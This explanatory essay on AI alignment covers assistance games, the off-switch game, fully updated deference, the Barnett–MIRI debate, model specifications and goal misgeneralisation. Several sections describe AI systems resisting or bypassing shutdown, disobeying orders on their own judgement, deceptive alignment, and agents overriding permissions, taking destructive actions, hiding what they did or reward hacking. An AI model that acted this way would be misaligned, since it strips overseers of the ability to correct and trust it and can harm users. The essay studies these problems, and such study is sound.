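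Human cooperation under an incomplete agreement depends on people being able to object. Neighbours complain, customers leave and legislators repeal bad laws. Such an agreement would be much riskier with a machine that acted before anyone could object, or that changed people's values until they no longer wanted to.

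## Can a machine act well while unsure what people want?

People can object to a machine's plans only if the machine lets them. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent objections, since they might stop it from achieving that objective. Russell wants to remove this reason by building machines that serve human preferences without being certain what those preferences are.

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell reduces the idea to three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them, ultimately, from human behaviour. Russell expects this uncertainty to make machines "more robust, controllable, and deferential".

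### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a mathematical model, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). Here *s* is the situation, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, so the robot starts with a prior, a probability for each possible θ, and updates it as it watches the person act. The robot needs no separate goal of learning θ, because learning θ helps it earn the shared reward.

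Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as someone acting alone, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. An assistance game also rewards the person for good teaching, such as showing the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot for asking useful questions, such as what a button does.

In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to this person and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would probably infer a strong preference and make 90 more paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that the preference is weak and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the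 robot's.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit on what a robot can learn from people who act as if they were alone. If an action is best under two different goals, seeing it can leave the robot uncertain which goal the person has, no matter how reliably the person chooses the best action. For example, someone who fills a kettle may want tea or instant coffee. A cooperative person who wants coffee could make that clear by getting out the coffee jar first.

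### A written objective as evidence

Writing an objective is also a kind of behaviour. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) asked what an engineer probably wanted, given the reward the engineer wrote and the situations it was written for.

In one example, Alice writes a scoring formula for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She forgets about lava and tests the robot only on maps without it. Her formula still gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that follows the formula literally may drive through it.

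Inverse reward design assumes that engineers usually write rewards that work well in the settings they have in mind:

*P*(written reward, given true reward) ∝ e^(β*V*)

*V* is how much true reward the robot would earn in those settings by following the written reward, and β is how good the engineer is at writing rewards. On maps without lava, a robot behaves the same way whatever score lava has, so Alice's formula is no evidence about lava, and the robot should remain unsure whether to cross it.

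Being unsure doesn't by itself make a robot cautious. If a robot estimates that crossing lava is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2, the average is 1, so it will cross if it maximises expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot plan for the worst reward that still seemed plausible. In a simulated world, it reliably avoided lava when it could identify each type of terrain directly. It did less well when it had to rely on a classifier trained without examples of lava.

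A robot that plans for the worst also avoids good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. And the method can't be expected to work unless the robot considers a reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest the robot use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine benefits from asking. A robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch, or switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

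Quanta Magazine illustrates the game with Robbie, a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Suppose Robbie estimates that the booking is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4.

- Booking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Letting Harriet decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Robbie does better by leaving the switch alone, because Harriet will use it only when the room would be bad for her. A power cut that stopped Robbie at random would not have this benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses what is best for them, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

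But Harriet may make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the room is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 15 × *e* = 6 − 12*e*.

This is better than nothing only while *e* is below one half. The table shows what happens as Robbie becomes more confident that she would like the room.

| Probability that the room is good | Booking at once | Deferring, if Harriet never errs | Gain from deferring | Deferring pays if her error rate is below |
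|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Once Robbie is certain what Harriet wants, deferring to her gains nothing, and any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to bypass her. Sometimes bypassing the human is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

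The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, confirm that a machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences.

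Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. If Robbie learned nothing about Harriet's tastes, it would have no basis for choosing which of a thousand hotels to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that maintaining a given incentive to defer reduces a robot's usefulness more when the robot has more options.

### Should a robot always obey?

A machine therefore defers less as it learns what people want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and may follow each one or do something else. If people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that models those people accurately and works out what they want does better on average than one that always obeys. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that really are best.

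This case for disobedience depends on how accurate the robot's model is. When the model left out things that people cared about, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, if Robbie's model includes only price and room size, Harriet will seem to be making a mistake when she refuses a large, cheap room above a nightclub. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of a more complex model.

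They also tested a safeguard. The robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model fits them, and if it doesn't, the robot keeps obeying. This helped when features were missing, but Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an error that the check would miss. Suppose a bug makes the robot treat two actions as the same. It will appear to predict every order perfectly but always carry out the wrong one of the two, so if the right one is shutting down, it will never shut down.

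Carey's main counterexample is a programming mistake in the reward. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one case in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot calculates the −50 as +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. It also ignores an order to shut down before the damage is done, because it calculates that stopping would lose the 54. Learning more about the person doesn't help, since the robot draws the wrong conclusion from the right information. The robot mistakes −50 for +54 in 5 per cent of cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5, while all the other cases together raise it by at most 1.9.

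If engineers force the robot to obey the shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But the robot may avoid the situation in which the button works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down. Giving the robot exactly the reward it would otherwise have received removes its incentive to resist at the button, but it still has an incentive to avoid the button if doing so brings even a tiny benefit.

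Ordinary testing might well catch a reversed sign, but people most need an off switch when testing has failed. Carey argues that the switch should not depend on the rest of the software being correct, and recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, raise a different objection that applies even to bug-free software. A machine that defers to people because it has more to learn about what they want will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. They call this the problem of fully updated deference.

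The hotel example shows why this can matter before the learning is finished. If Robbie could disable the switch and read Harriet's old emails to find out for certain whether she would like the room, that would be worth 6. If Harriet makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, letting her decide is worth only 4.8, so Robbie does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their proof assumes the person's decision is the robot's only source of information.

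If Robbie understands the emails correctly, Harriet gets what she wants and loses little by not having a switch. But Robbie's model of her may be wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a deliberately absurd example of a machine that is wrongly certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it finds out that they like red, kills them and makes red paperclips.

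A machine that assumes people's errors are random could make the same kind of mistake about the person who scrolls until one in the morning. After observing a year of these late nights, it may be almost certain that the person prefers videos to sleep, and could treat their plea to lock the phone as another random error.

Russell answered the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky, reported in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. He argued that a machine could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero at the start. With a broader prior, it would keep acting cautiously, asking permission and observing for as long as it could learn more. There would be no need to stop it if it planned only to keep observing and this was guaranteed to be harmless, and if there was any doubt, it would have a reason to ask.

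Yudkowsky replied that the machine doesn't have to be certain before it stops learning. It will stop when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and because it can foresee that point, it may resist being shut down even before reaching it. A defender of Russell could answer that when the stakes are high, even a little extra evidence is worth a long wait. Waiting would delay the problem, but it wouldn't help if the machine misread all the evidence.

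Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much a small error would matter. Russell considered a machine whose prior excludes people's true preferences but includes a close approximation that would give people 99.9 per cent of the achievable value. He thought this outcome would probably be far better than people could manage alone. Yudkowsky expects that any learning rule anyone can now state would end up so far from human values that optimising the result would destroy everything people care about.

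Russell's figure measures the value lost, which may differ greatly from the model's inaccuracy. In the town dividing its budget, leaving drains out did far more harm than halving their weight. A broad prior makes an omission less likely, but it can't correct a false assumption about how people's behaviour reflects their goals.

### From paperclips to houses

Early assistance games were small, typically with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve them, which also relaxed the assumption that people are rational. But the games remained far simpler than the tasks people want help with.

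Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger assistance game in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan, and the assistant has to work out how to help without seeing it. There are more than 10^400 possible plans. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose one for each wrong change.

A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were usually wrong and lost it points. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict both the plan and the person's next actions. It uses these predictions to search through possible moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess. The table shows how it performed with a simulated person, compared with two assistants trained by imitation.

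| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict what people do | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Then trained on an expert assistant's moves | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on an expert's moves and 4.0 for a human expert. With its help, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. AssistanceZero learned from corrections, so if it built the walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

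These are good results for a task with so many possible goals. But Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with a full version of RLHF, which they thought would be hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft. The game also doesn't raise the hardest questions about what people want, because every builder had a definite plan and the designers knew exactly how to score it. And the assistant had nothing to gain by disabling an off switch, so the experiment doesn't test whether uncertainty keeps a machine under control.

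Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch a version for language models. The user's task would be hidden from the assistant, each message would count as a move, and a second language model that knew the task would judge the result at the end of the conversation. RLHF usually rewards a single answer, which discourages questions, but this assistant would benefit from asking about anything unclear. A coding assistant scored on hidden tests would also have a reason to find bugs the user hadn't noticed.

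Current agents don't reliably act well when they are unsure what people want. In the AM-Bench tests from 2026, they rarely asked about constraints missing from their instructions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) proposes that an agent should learn when to act and when to ask, with the off-switch game as a special case. Its agent asks because of the rewards it learned from rather than uncertainty about what the person wants, so designers would have to get those rewards right.

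### Does the specification problem go away?

Russell's approach leaves less to specify. Nobody has to list Harriet's tastes in hotels or every house that someone might build. Russell compares this to writing a method for finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, which is much easier than guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves.

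But we can't check a machine's conclusions about what people want the way we can check a square root, by multiplying it by itself. Behaviour alone can't reveal people's goals, so designers must still specify which goals are possible and what kinds of mistakes people make.

Laidlaw and colleagues faced this choice even in Minecraft. They tried eight models of how people build. The two that assumed people act almost optimally predicted real players' moves badly, so the team chose one that combined imitation of real players with planning. They could check the models against both the players' moves and the plans the players were following. For the person who scrolls, designers can check whether a model predicts another late night, but not whether the model is right that the person wants one.

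Quanta Magazine reports that Russell himself regards human irrationality and changing preferences as the two main challenges. A machine could deal with the second by learning people's "meta-preferences", their preferences about how their preferences may be changed. But it would have to infer these from behaviour too, using another model that could be wrong.

The problem therefore becomes how to specify the machine's model of the human. This is worthwhile because the machine can use later evidence to correct many mistakes in what people told it to do. But it can't be relied on to correct a mistake in the model it uses to interpret that evidence, so people still need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the model.

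In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes making deference a goal in itself and ranking both this goal and keeping the off switch available above the machine's task. Robbie would then leave the switch alone even if it was certain that Harriet would love the room. Designers would still have to specify what counts as deferring and as interfering with the switch, but they wouldn't need to know Harriet's taste in hotels.

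## Do language models already understand what people want?

A robot in an assistance game starts with almost no information about what its user wants, but a language model has already learned a great deal about human wants from an enormous amount of text in which people ask for things, complain about what they got and judge one another's conduct. If someone asks a current model how to get their mother out of a burning building, it won't suggest blowing up the gas main. Since 2023, AI safety researchers have argued about whether this knowledge makes the specification problem much easier than they used to think.

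### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models already understand what people want. He was writing about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), particularly Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger.

Barnett distinguishes a machine that understands human values from an explicit function that scores how good any outcome is. A machine might understand people perfectly but lie or stay silent, which would make its knowledge useless to an engineer. The engineer could consult a function at any time, or connect it to a system that searches for high-scoring plans. MIRI called producing such a function the value identification problem, and Barnett quotes its staff describing the problem as hard. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse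 orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, because Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about.

GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett concluded that engineers could soon describe an outcome to a model, ask whether it was good, and use the answer as the missing function. He expected the model's answers to be about as good as an ordinary person's. He thought Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* implied the same standard, because it refers to the judgements "you would make".

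Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that anyone had completely solved the problem of identifying them. He also accepted that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

### The reply from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that Barnett had found progress on the easy part of the problem, predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the hard part is getting a chosen goal into a machine's preferences, and the complexity of human values makes this harder because developers have more to transfer correctly. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. They would be useful if the machine could work, but they don't address the reason it can't.

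Bensinger argued that a machine's beliefs should be easier to improve than its preferences. A machine with false beliefs about chemistry will make bad predictions, and whatever makes it reason badly about chemistry will probably hurt its reasoning elsewhere, so training for accuracy corrects many errors at once. But a machine that cares about the wrong things can predict experiments just as well as one that cares about the right things. One critic replied that developers control the training signal, so they can penalise bad behaviour as firmly as bad predictions. They can do this when they recognise the behaviour as bad, but a machine with the wrong goal might behave well in training because doing so served that goal.

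Another exchange concerned whether an engineer might now need to write only a short objective, such as "ask the model what is good, and do that", if a model can judge outcomes. An opponent replied that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger knows nothing about the decision and takes too long, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision. This is an advantage, but the system still has to act on the answer.

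### Two readings of the genie

Both sides appeal to Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering people who argued that a machine too stupid to understand "be friendly" would be too stupid to hurt anyone, while a machine clever enough to understand would obey.

MIRI's defenders cite the essay for its distinction between knowledge and motivation. A machine can know exactly what its makers meant without being motivated to do it, so understanding people better doesn't necessarily make it safer.

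Barnett reads the essay as a warning about specification. On his reading, the genie cares about the objective its programmers gave it and maximises it exactly, but does not care what they intended. The programmers' mistake was to write the wrong objective, so a tool that helped them write a better one would make the genie safer.

Bensinger's text supports Barnett's account of how the disaster happens, since it traces the machine's actions to its programmers' imperfect understanding of human values. But it also makes a point about timing that both readings leave out. Bensinger assumed that programmers would write the goal of a simple "seed" system, which would then improve itself into a superintelligence. By the time the machine understood people well enough to help write the goal, it would already have a different one. Telling the seed to adopt good values later would not solve this, because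 the programmers would have to put that instruction into code too.

Language models reversed this order, because they could discuss human values years before anyone had built a superintelligence. Developers can therefore use the models' judgement while still shaping the goals of later systems. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language this well so early. Yudkowsky has conceded that a perfect black box for evaluating outcomes might simplify some approaches to alignment, but he thinks they would still fail because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue a chosen goal.

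A year later, Barnett wrote that careless wording had led people to misread his post, and he restated his main claim as one about behaviour. He said that around 2015 many safety writers expected a general AI to follow an assigned goal rigidly to its logical extreme, but language models usually follow instructions as the user intended. This claim is more useful than the one about what MIRI believed, because people can test it.

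### Comparing models with human judges

The best evidence for Barnett's side comes from a study of everyday manners, *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). It used 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours, such as laughing or reading, with one of 15 situations, such as a bus or a job interview. Each of 555 Americans had rated 50 of the scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5 then estimated the average rating for every scenario.

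GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average than the ratings of any of the 555 people. When the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers, the only kind people could give, it still did better than all but two people. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7 per cent of the people, GPT-5 than 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0 per cent. Developers have since replaced all these models with stronger ones.

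The comparison favors the models, because they were predicting the average rating while the people were giving their own. Someone who sees nothing wrong with singing on a bus counts as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared norm is. That seems right for belching in church, but less so for taking a dog to a bar.

GPT-4.5 also made some large mistakes.

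| Behaviour | GPT-4.5's estimate | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 3.02 | 7.72 |
| Reading in church | 2.73 | 6.43 |
| Running at a football game | 7.77 | 4.55 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 7.85 | 5.39 |

The models tended to make the same mistakes, so a developer who used one model to check another's judgement would catch fewer errors than if their mistakes were independent.

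The results are less consistent for moral questions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people have rated models' moral advice as comparable to or better than that of professional ethicists. But the same review describes models whose judgements of particular cases don't fit the principles they endorse, and models that change their justifications to suit the apparent identity of the person asking. Barnett's function would have to assign an outcome the same value no matter who asked about it.

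*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses comparisons between language models' answers and people's answers in the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. Large models agreed closely with people's overall preferences but exaggerated them. When people leaned towards one option, the models chose it almost every time. If cars used such a model, the preference of a 60 per cent majority could decide nearly every crash. How well the models matched people's views also depended on the language of the question, with close agreement in some languages and poor agreement in others.

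Different models can also make different moral judgments. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) tested 21 models on stories in which one person either helps or doesn't help another. Nearly all judged it good to help a good person and bad to refuse. When the other person had a bad reputation, the models' judgments varied widely, even between two versions of Claude. People also find this case harder.

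*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) gave models a psychological survey that measures how much weight people give to different kinds of moral concern. The models' answers differed from those of a nationally representative sample of people, and the differences grew as models became more capable. This needn't contradict the results on manners, because Strimling and colleagues asked what Americans would say on average, whereas Kirgis tried to draw out the models' own value judgements. A model may know the average opinion well without sharing it. An engineer who wanted to use a model as a value function would have to choose between asking "would people approve of this?" and "is this good?", and the answers might differ.

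### What models do with vague instructions

A model that can rate behaviour accurately may still misjudge what a particular user wants. In their tests of AI agents, Huang and colleagues made some instructions ambiguous instead of removing them. In one task, they replaced a request for a precise line count with one for a suitable summary. In another, they banned clearly secret material but described tools that read protected profiles as resources for the job.

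Agents completed about 26 per cent of tasks when the goal was ambiguous, compared with 77 per cent when they had full instructions. They followed the rules in about 47 per cent of runs when the rules were ambiguous, compared with 5 per cent when the rules were missing. So the agents used hints, but not reliably.

These figures understate how well the agents understood people, because some instructions had several reasonable readings and the test accepted only one. For example, nobody could tell from "a suitable summary" that the user wanted a line count. A sensible assistant would ask, but agents that asked got no reply.

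Feedback helps a great deal when users can give it. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) had eight models build websites from vague requests. Their first attempts were much worse than they would have been with clear requests, but this gap largely closed within three rounds of feedback. The quality of a model's first attempt had little to do with how well it used feedback. However, another language model played the user, and real users might explain themselves less well. A person can also look at a website and reject it, but rejecting an agent's work doesn't help if the agent has already deleted something.

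Many users have complained about AI agents that go too far. The 2026 collection *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving, taken from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. It classes 43.4 per cent of them as "overeagerness", which its accompanying essay describes as overriding permissions or safeguards to finish a task. Destructive actions were involved in 17.2 per cent, and a report could belong to both groups. Most of the incidents did little or no lasting damage, but 121 caused irreversible or critical harm.

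Nobody verified these reports, and a language model assigned the labels. People are more likely to post about an agent that wiped their files than about one that behaved, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each report. The collection shows that overreach happens in many forms but can't show how common it is. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher who gives agents large and difficult tasks describes some overeagerness, but not that much.

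The reports also rarely show whether an agent misunderstood what the user wanted or ignored it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. An agent that hides what it did probably understood what the user wanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated on tasks but showed that they knew users would object.

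### Writing the objective in prose

Developers already rely on models' understanding of people when they write objectives. They write a document, often called a model specification, that describes how a model should behave in ordinary language rather than as a formula. They then use it to train and evaluate the model.

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. The document sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, and then instructions from the user. It also lists default behaviours that developers and users can change. Suppose a developer tells a maths tutoring model not to give away answers. If a student orders it to solve the problem anyway, the model should keep tutoring, because the developer's instruction outranks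 the student's. Within these limits, OpenAI wants the model to follow the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Anthropic explains its reasons at length and hopes that Claude will apply them to cases nobody foresaw. It worries that a rigid rule can teach Claude the wrong lesson. For example, if Claude always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't help the person, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. Anthropic keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for the gravest cases, such as helping someone make biological weapons. It also asks Claude to give human oversight of AI a very high priority, even over Claude's broader ethical judgement.

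The constitution describes helpfulness using distinctions close to those in this debate. Claude should consider what a person asks for, the goal behind the request, and the standards they expect but don't mention. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but not necessarily fix them. It should also respect the person's right to make their own decisions and consider their long-term well-being.

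Both companies use rules and judgement, in different proportions. Clear rules let outsiders check whether a model has broken one, and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. Judgement can fill gaps in the rules, much as Frydlinger and Hart hoped loyalty and equity would do in contracts. How well it does so depends on how well the model understands the principles.

The constitution has about 23,000 words, or roughly a million bits at eight bits a character. That is far more than the 13,333 bits that Yudkowsky used as a sample figure for the complexity of human values, so length evidently didn't stop people from writing their wishes down. The document would still be useless to the Outcome Pump. Anthropic can write "honest" without defining it only because Claude has already learned what people mean by the word.

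### Stress-testing the specifications

Long documents can contradict themselves. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes an automated search for such contradictions. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must put one value ahead of another, then compared the responses of twelve leading models.

Researchers have found model specifications with principles that contradict one another, passages open to several interpretations, and guidance too coarse to distinguish better answers from worse ones. For example, a specification might require a model both to respect users' choices and to protect their well-being, without settling which should take priority when someone asks for help with a three-day fast.

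Scenarios where the models disagreed strongly had 5 to 13 times as many violations of the specification as other scenarios. Developers can therefore use disagreement to find passages that need rewriting, without having people read hundreds of thousands of answers. Disagreement is an imperfect signal, since models from different companies may disagree only because their makers have different priorities. The researchers found that families of models consistently favoured different values. Agreement is also weak evidence that a passage is clear, because models can make the same mistake, as they did about manners.

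The results show that a model's understanding of English isn't enough when its developers haven't decided what they want. Someone at the company has to say whether a person's decision to fast or their well-being comes first, or leave the model to decide. The researchers chose scenarios that force a hard choice, so the results don't show how often a specification fails in ordinary use.

### Is ordinary judgement enough?

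Barnett thinks it would be unreasonable to demand much better moral judgement than people have. He points out that Yudkowsky has said he is asking only for a superintelligence that almost certainly won't kill everyone, not for one with exactly human values. An ordinary person or a current model can recognise that killing everyone is bad.

Goodhart's law applies to a model used as a judge, as it does to any proxy. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets an excellent score from the judge. Someone who submits ten plans has a 0.1 per cent chance of including one of these. A system that searches a million plans will find about a hundred, and will choose one of them if it scores higher than the good plans.

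A system might also interfere with the judge. The Outcome Pump in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* has a button that users can press if they regret a wish, but in one version a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach it. Barnett is more optimistic about supervision, arguing that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it and that developers can use tools without goals of their own to help monitor systems. This is plausible for much software, but Wen and colleagues found that training can make a model's wrong answers harder for people to catch.

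Ordinary judgement helps least with questions that most people can't answer. Großmann's drug company, for example, was doing work that seemed harmless until a new pathogen turned up. If asked what people would think of the work, a model could correctly predict that they would call it harmless. An engineer could instead ask what people would think if they understood all the consequences, but then the answer would depend on the model's knowledge of biology as well as of people. Researchers couldn't check that answer with a survey, the way Strimling and colleagues checked GPT-4.5.

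Yudkowsky doubts that everyday morality is the right goal for a superintelligence. He would rather give it goals such as accepting correction or having little impact on the world, which he thinks models don't learn from training text because people don't have those values. One reply is that people, including Yudkowsky, have written a great deal about these ideas, so models have learned about them too. It is harder to know whether a model would apply them correctly in a situation that nobody has written about.

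How much this matters depends on how capable the system is. Carlsmith is less worried about somewhat alien motivations in AIs of intermediate ability. These AIs could help with safety research, and he thinks making them safe is human researchers' most direct responsibility. People can still check much of what such AIs do, and ordinary judgement may be enough to catch their worst ideas. MIRI's defenders reply that these AIs will also help design their successors. A small error in the first system's standard of what is good could then grow over several generations, until people could no longer judge the results.

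## Would a machine given the right objective pursue it?

Suppose someone writes an objective that captures everything people want and trains a machine on it. Training makes behaviour that scored well more likely, but it does not copy the objective into the machine. The machine may have scored well by pursuing the objective or by pursuing something else that earned the same scores. People can't tell which from the scores, and they may already rely on the machine by the time they find out.

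### Red doors

Hubinger and colleagues set out this argument in 2019. They distinguished the job a designer selects a system for from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle because a designer chose a shape that does this, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do it. A trained network may likewise be a collection of habits that happen to work. Or it may search through possible plans for the one that scores best by some internal standard, in which case they call it a mesa-optimizer. The network acquires this standard because it produced good scores in training, not because a programmer wrote it.

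In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in the training mazes is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. A training method that uses only the rewards will make the same adjustments whichever goal the designer intended. Which goal the agent learns depends on other things, such as whether colour is easier to detect than shape. If it later enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may navigate just as skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

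Hubinger and colleagues also compared training to evolution. Natural selection favours passing on genes, but it produced people who care about other things and sometimes decide not to have children. They offered this only as an illustration, and the comparison is limited because developers, unlike natural selection, can test a system partway through training and correct it.

Testing helps less if the system understands the training process. A system with a goal of its own might work out the training objective and satisfy it only to keep training from changing that goal. Hubinger and colleagues called this deceptive alignment.

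### The agent that ran past the coin

The first experiments showed a much simpler failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

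The CoastRunners boat had earned points for the wrong thing. Here the reward was correct in every training level, and the agent still learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to new situations but the intended goal does not. To distinguish it from ordinary incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path through the new levels, τ. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as a device that follows fixed rules without a goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

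*p*(τ, if it pursues a goal) > *p*(τ, if it is a device).

An agent that kept falling into the first pit would also earn little, but nobody would need a goal to explain why.

The score alone can make this failure look like partial success. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent, included to show how often an agent would pick up the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small lead may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

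It isn't always clear that the agent has made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so either choice was a reasonable guess.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that if the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in a level. One could therefore call the original problem a specification failure after all. The training levels were part of how the goal was specified, and they didn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level, much as the box-moving robot's reward left out the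 vase. But a designer can vary the coin's position only after noticing that it always coincides with the end of the level, and a system that learns from real-world tasks will encounter a vast number of such coincidences.

### What should count as alignment?

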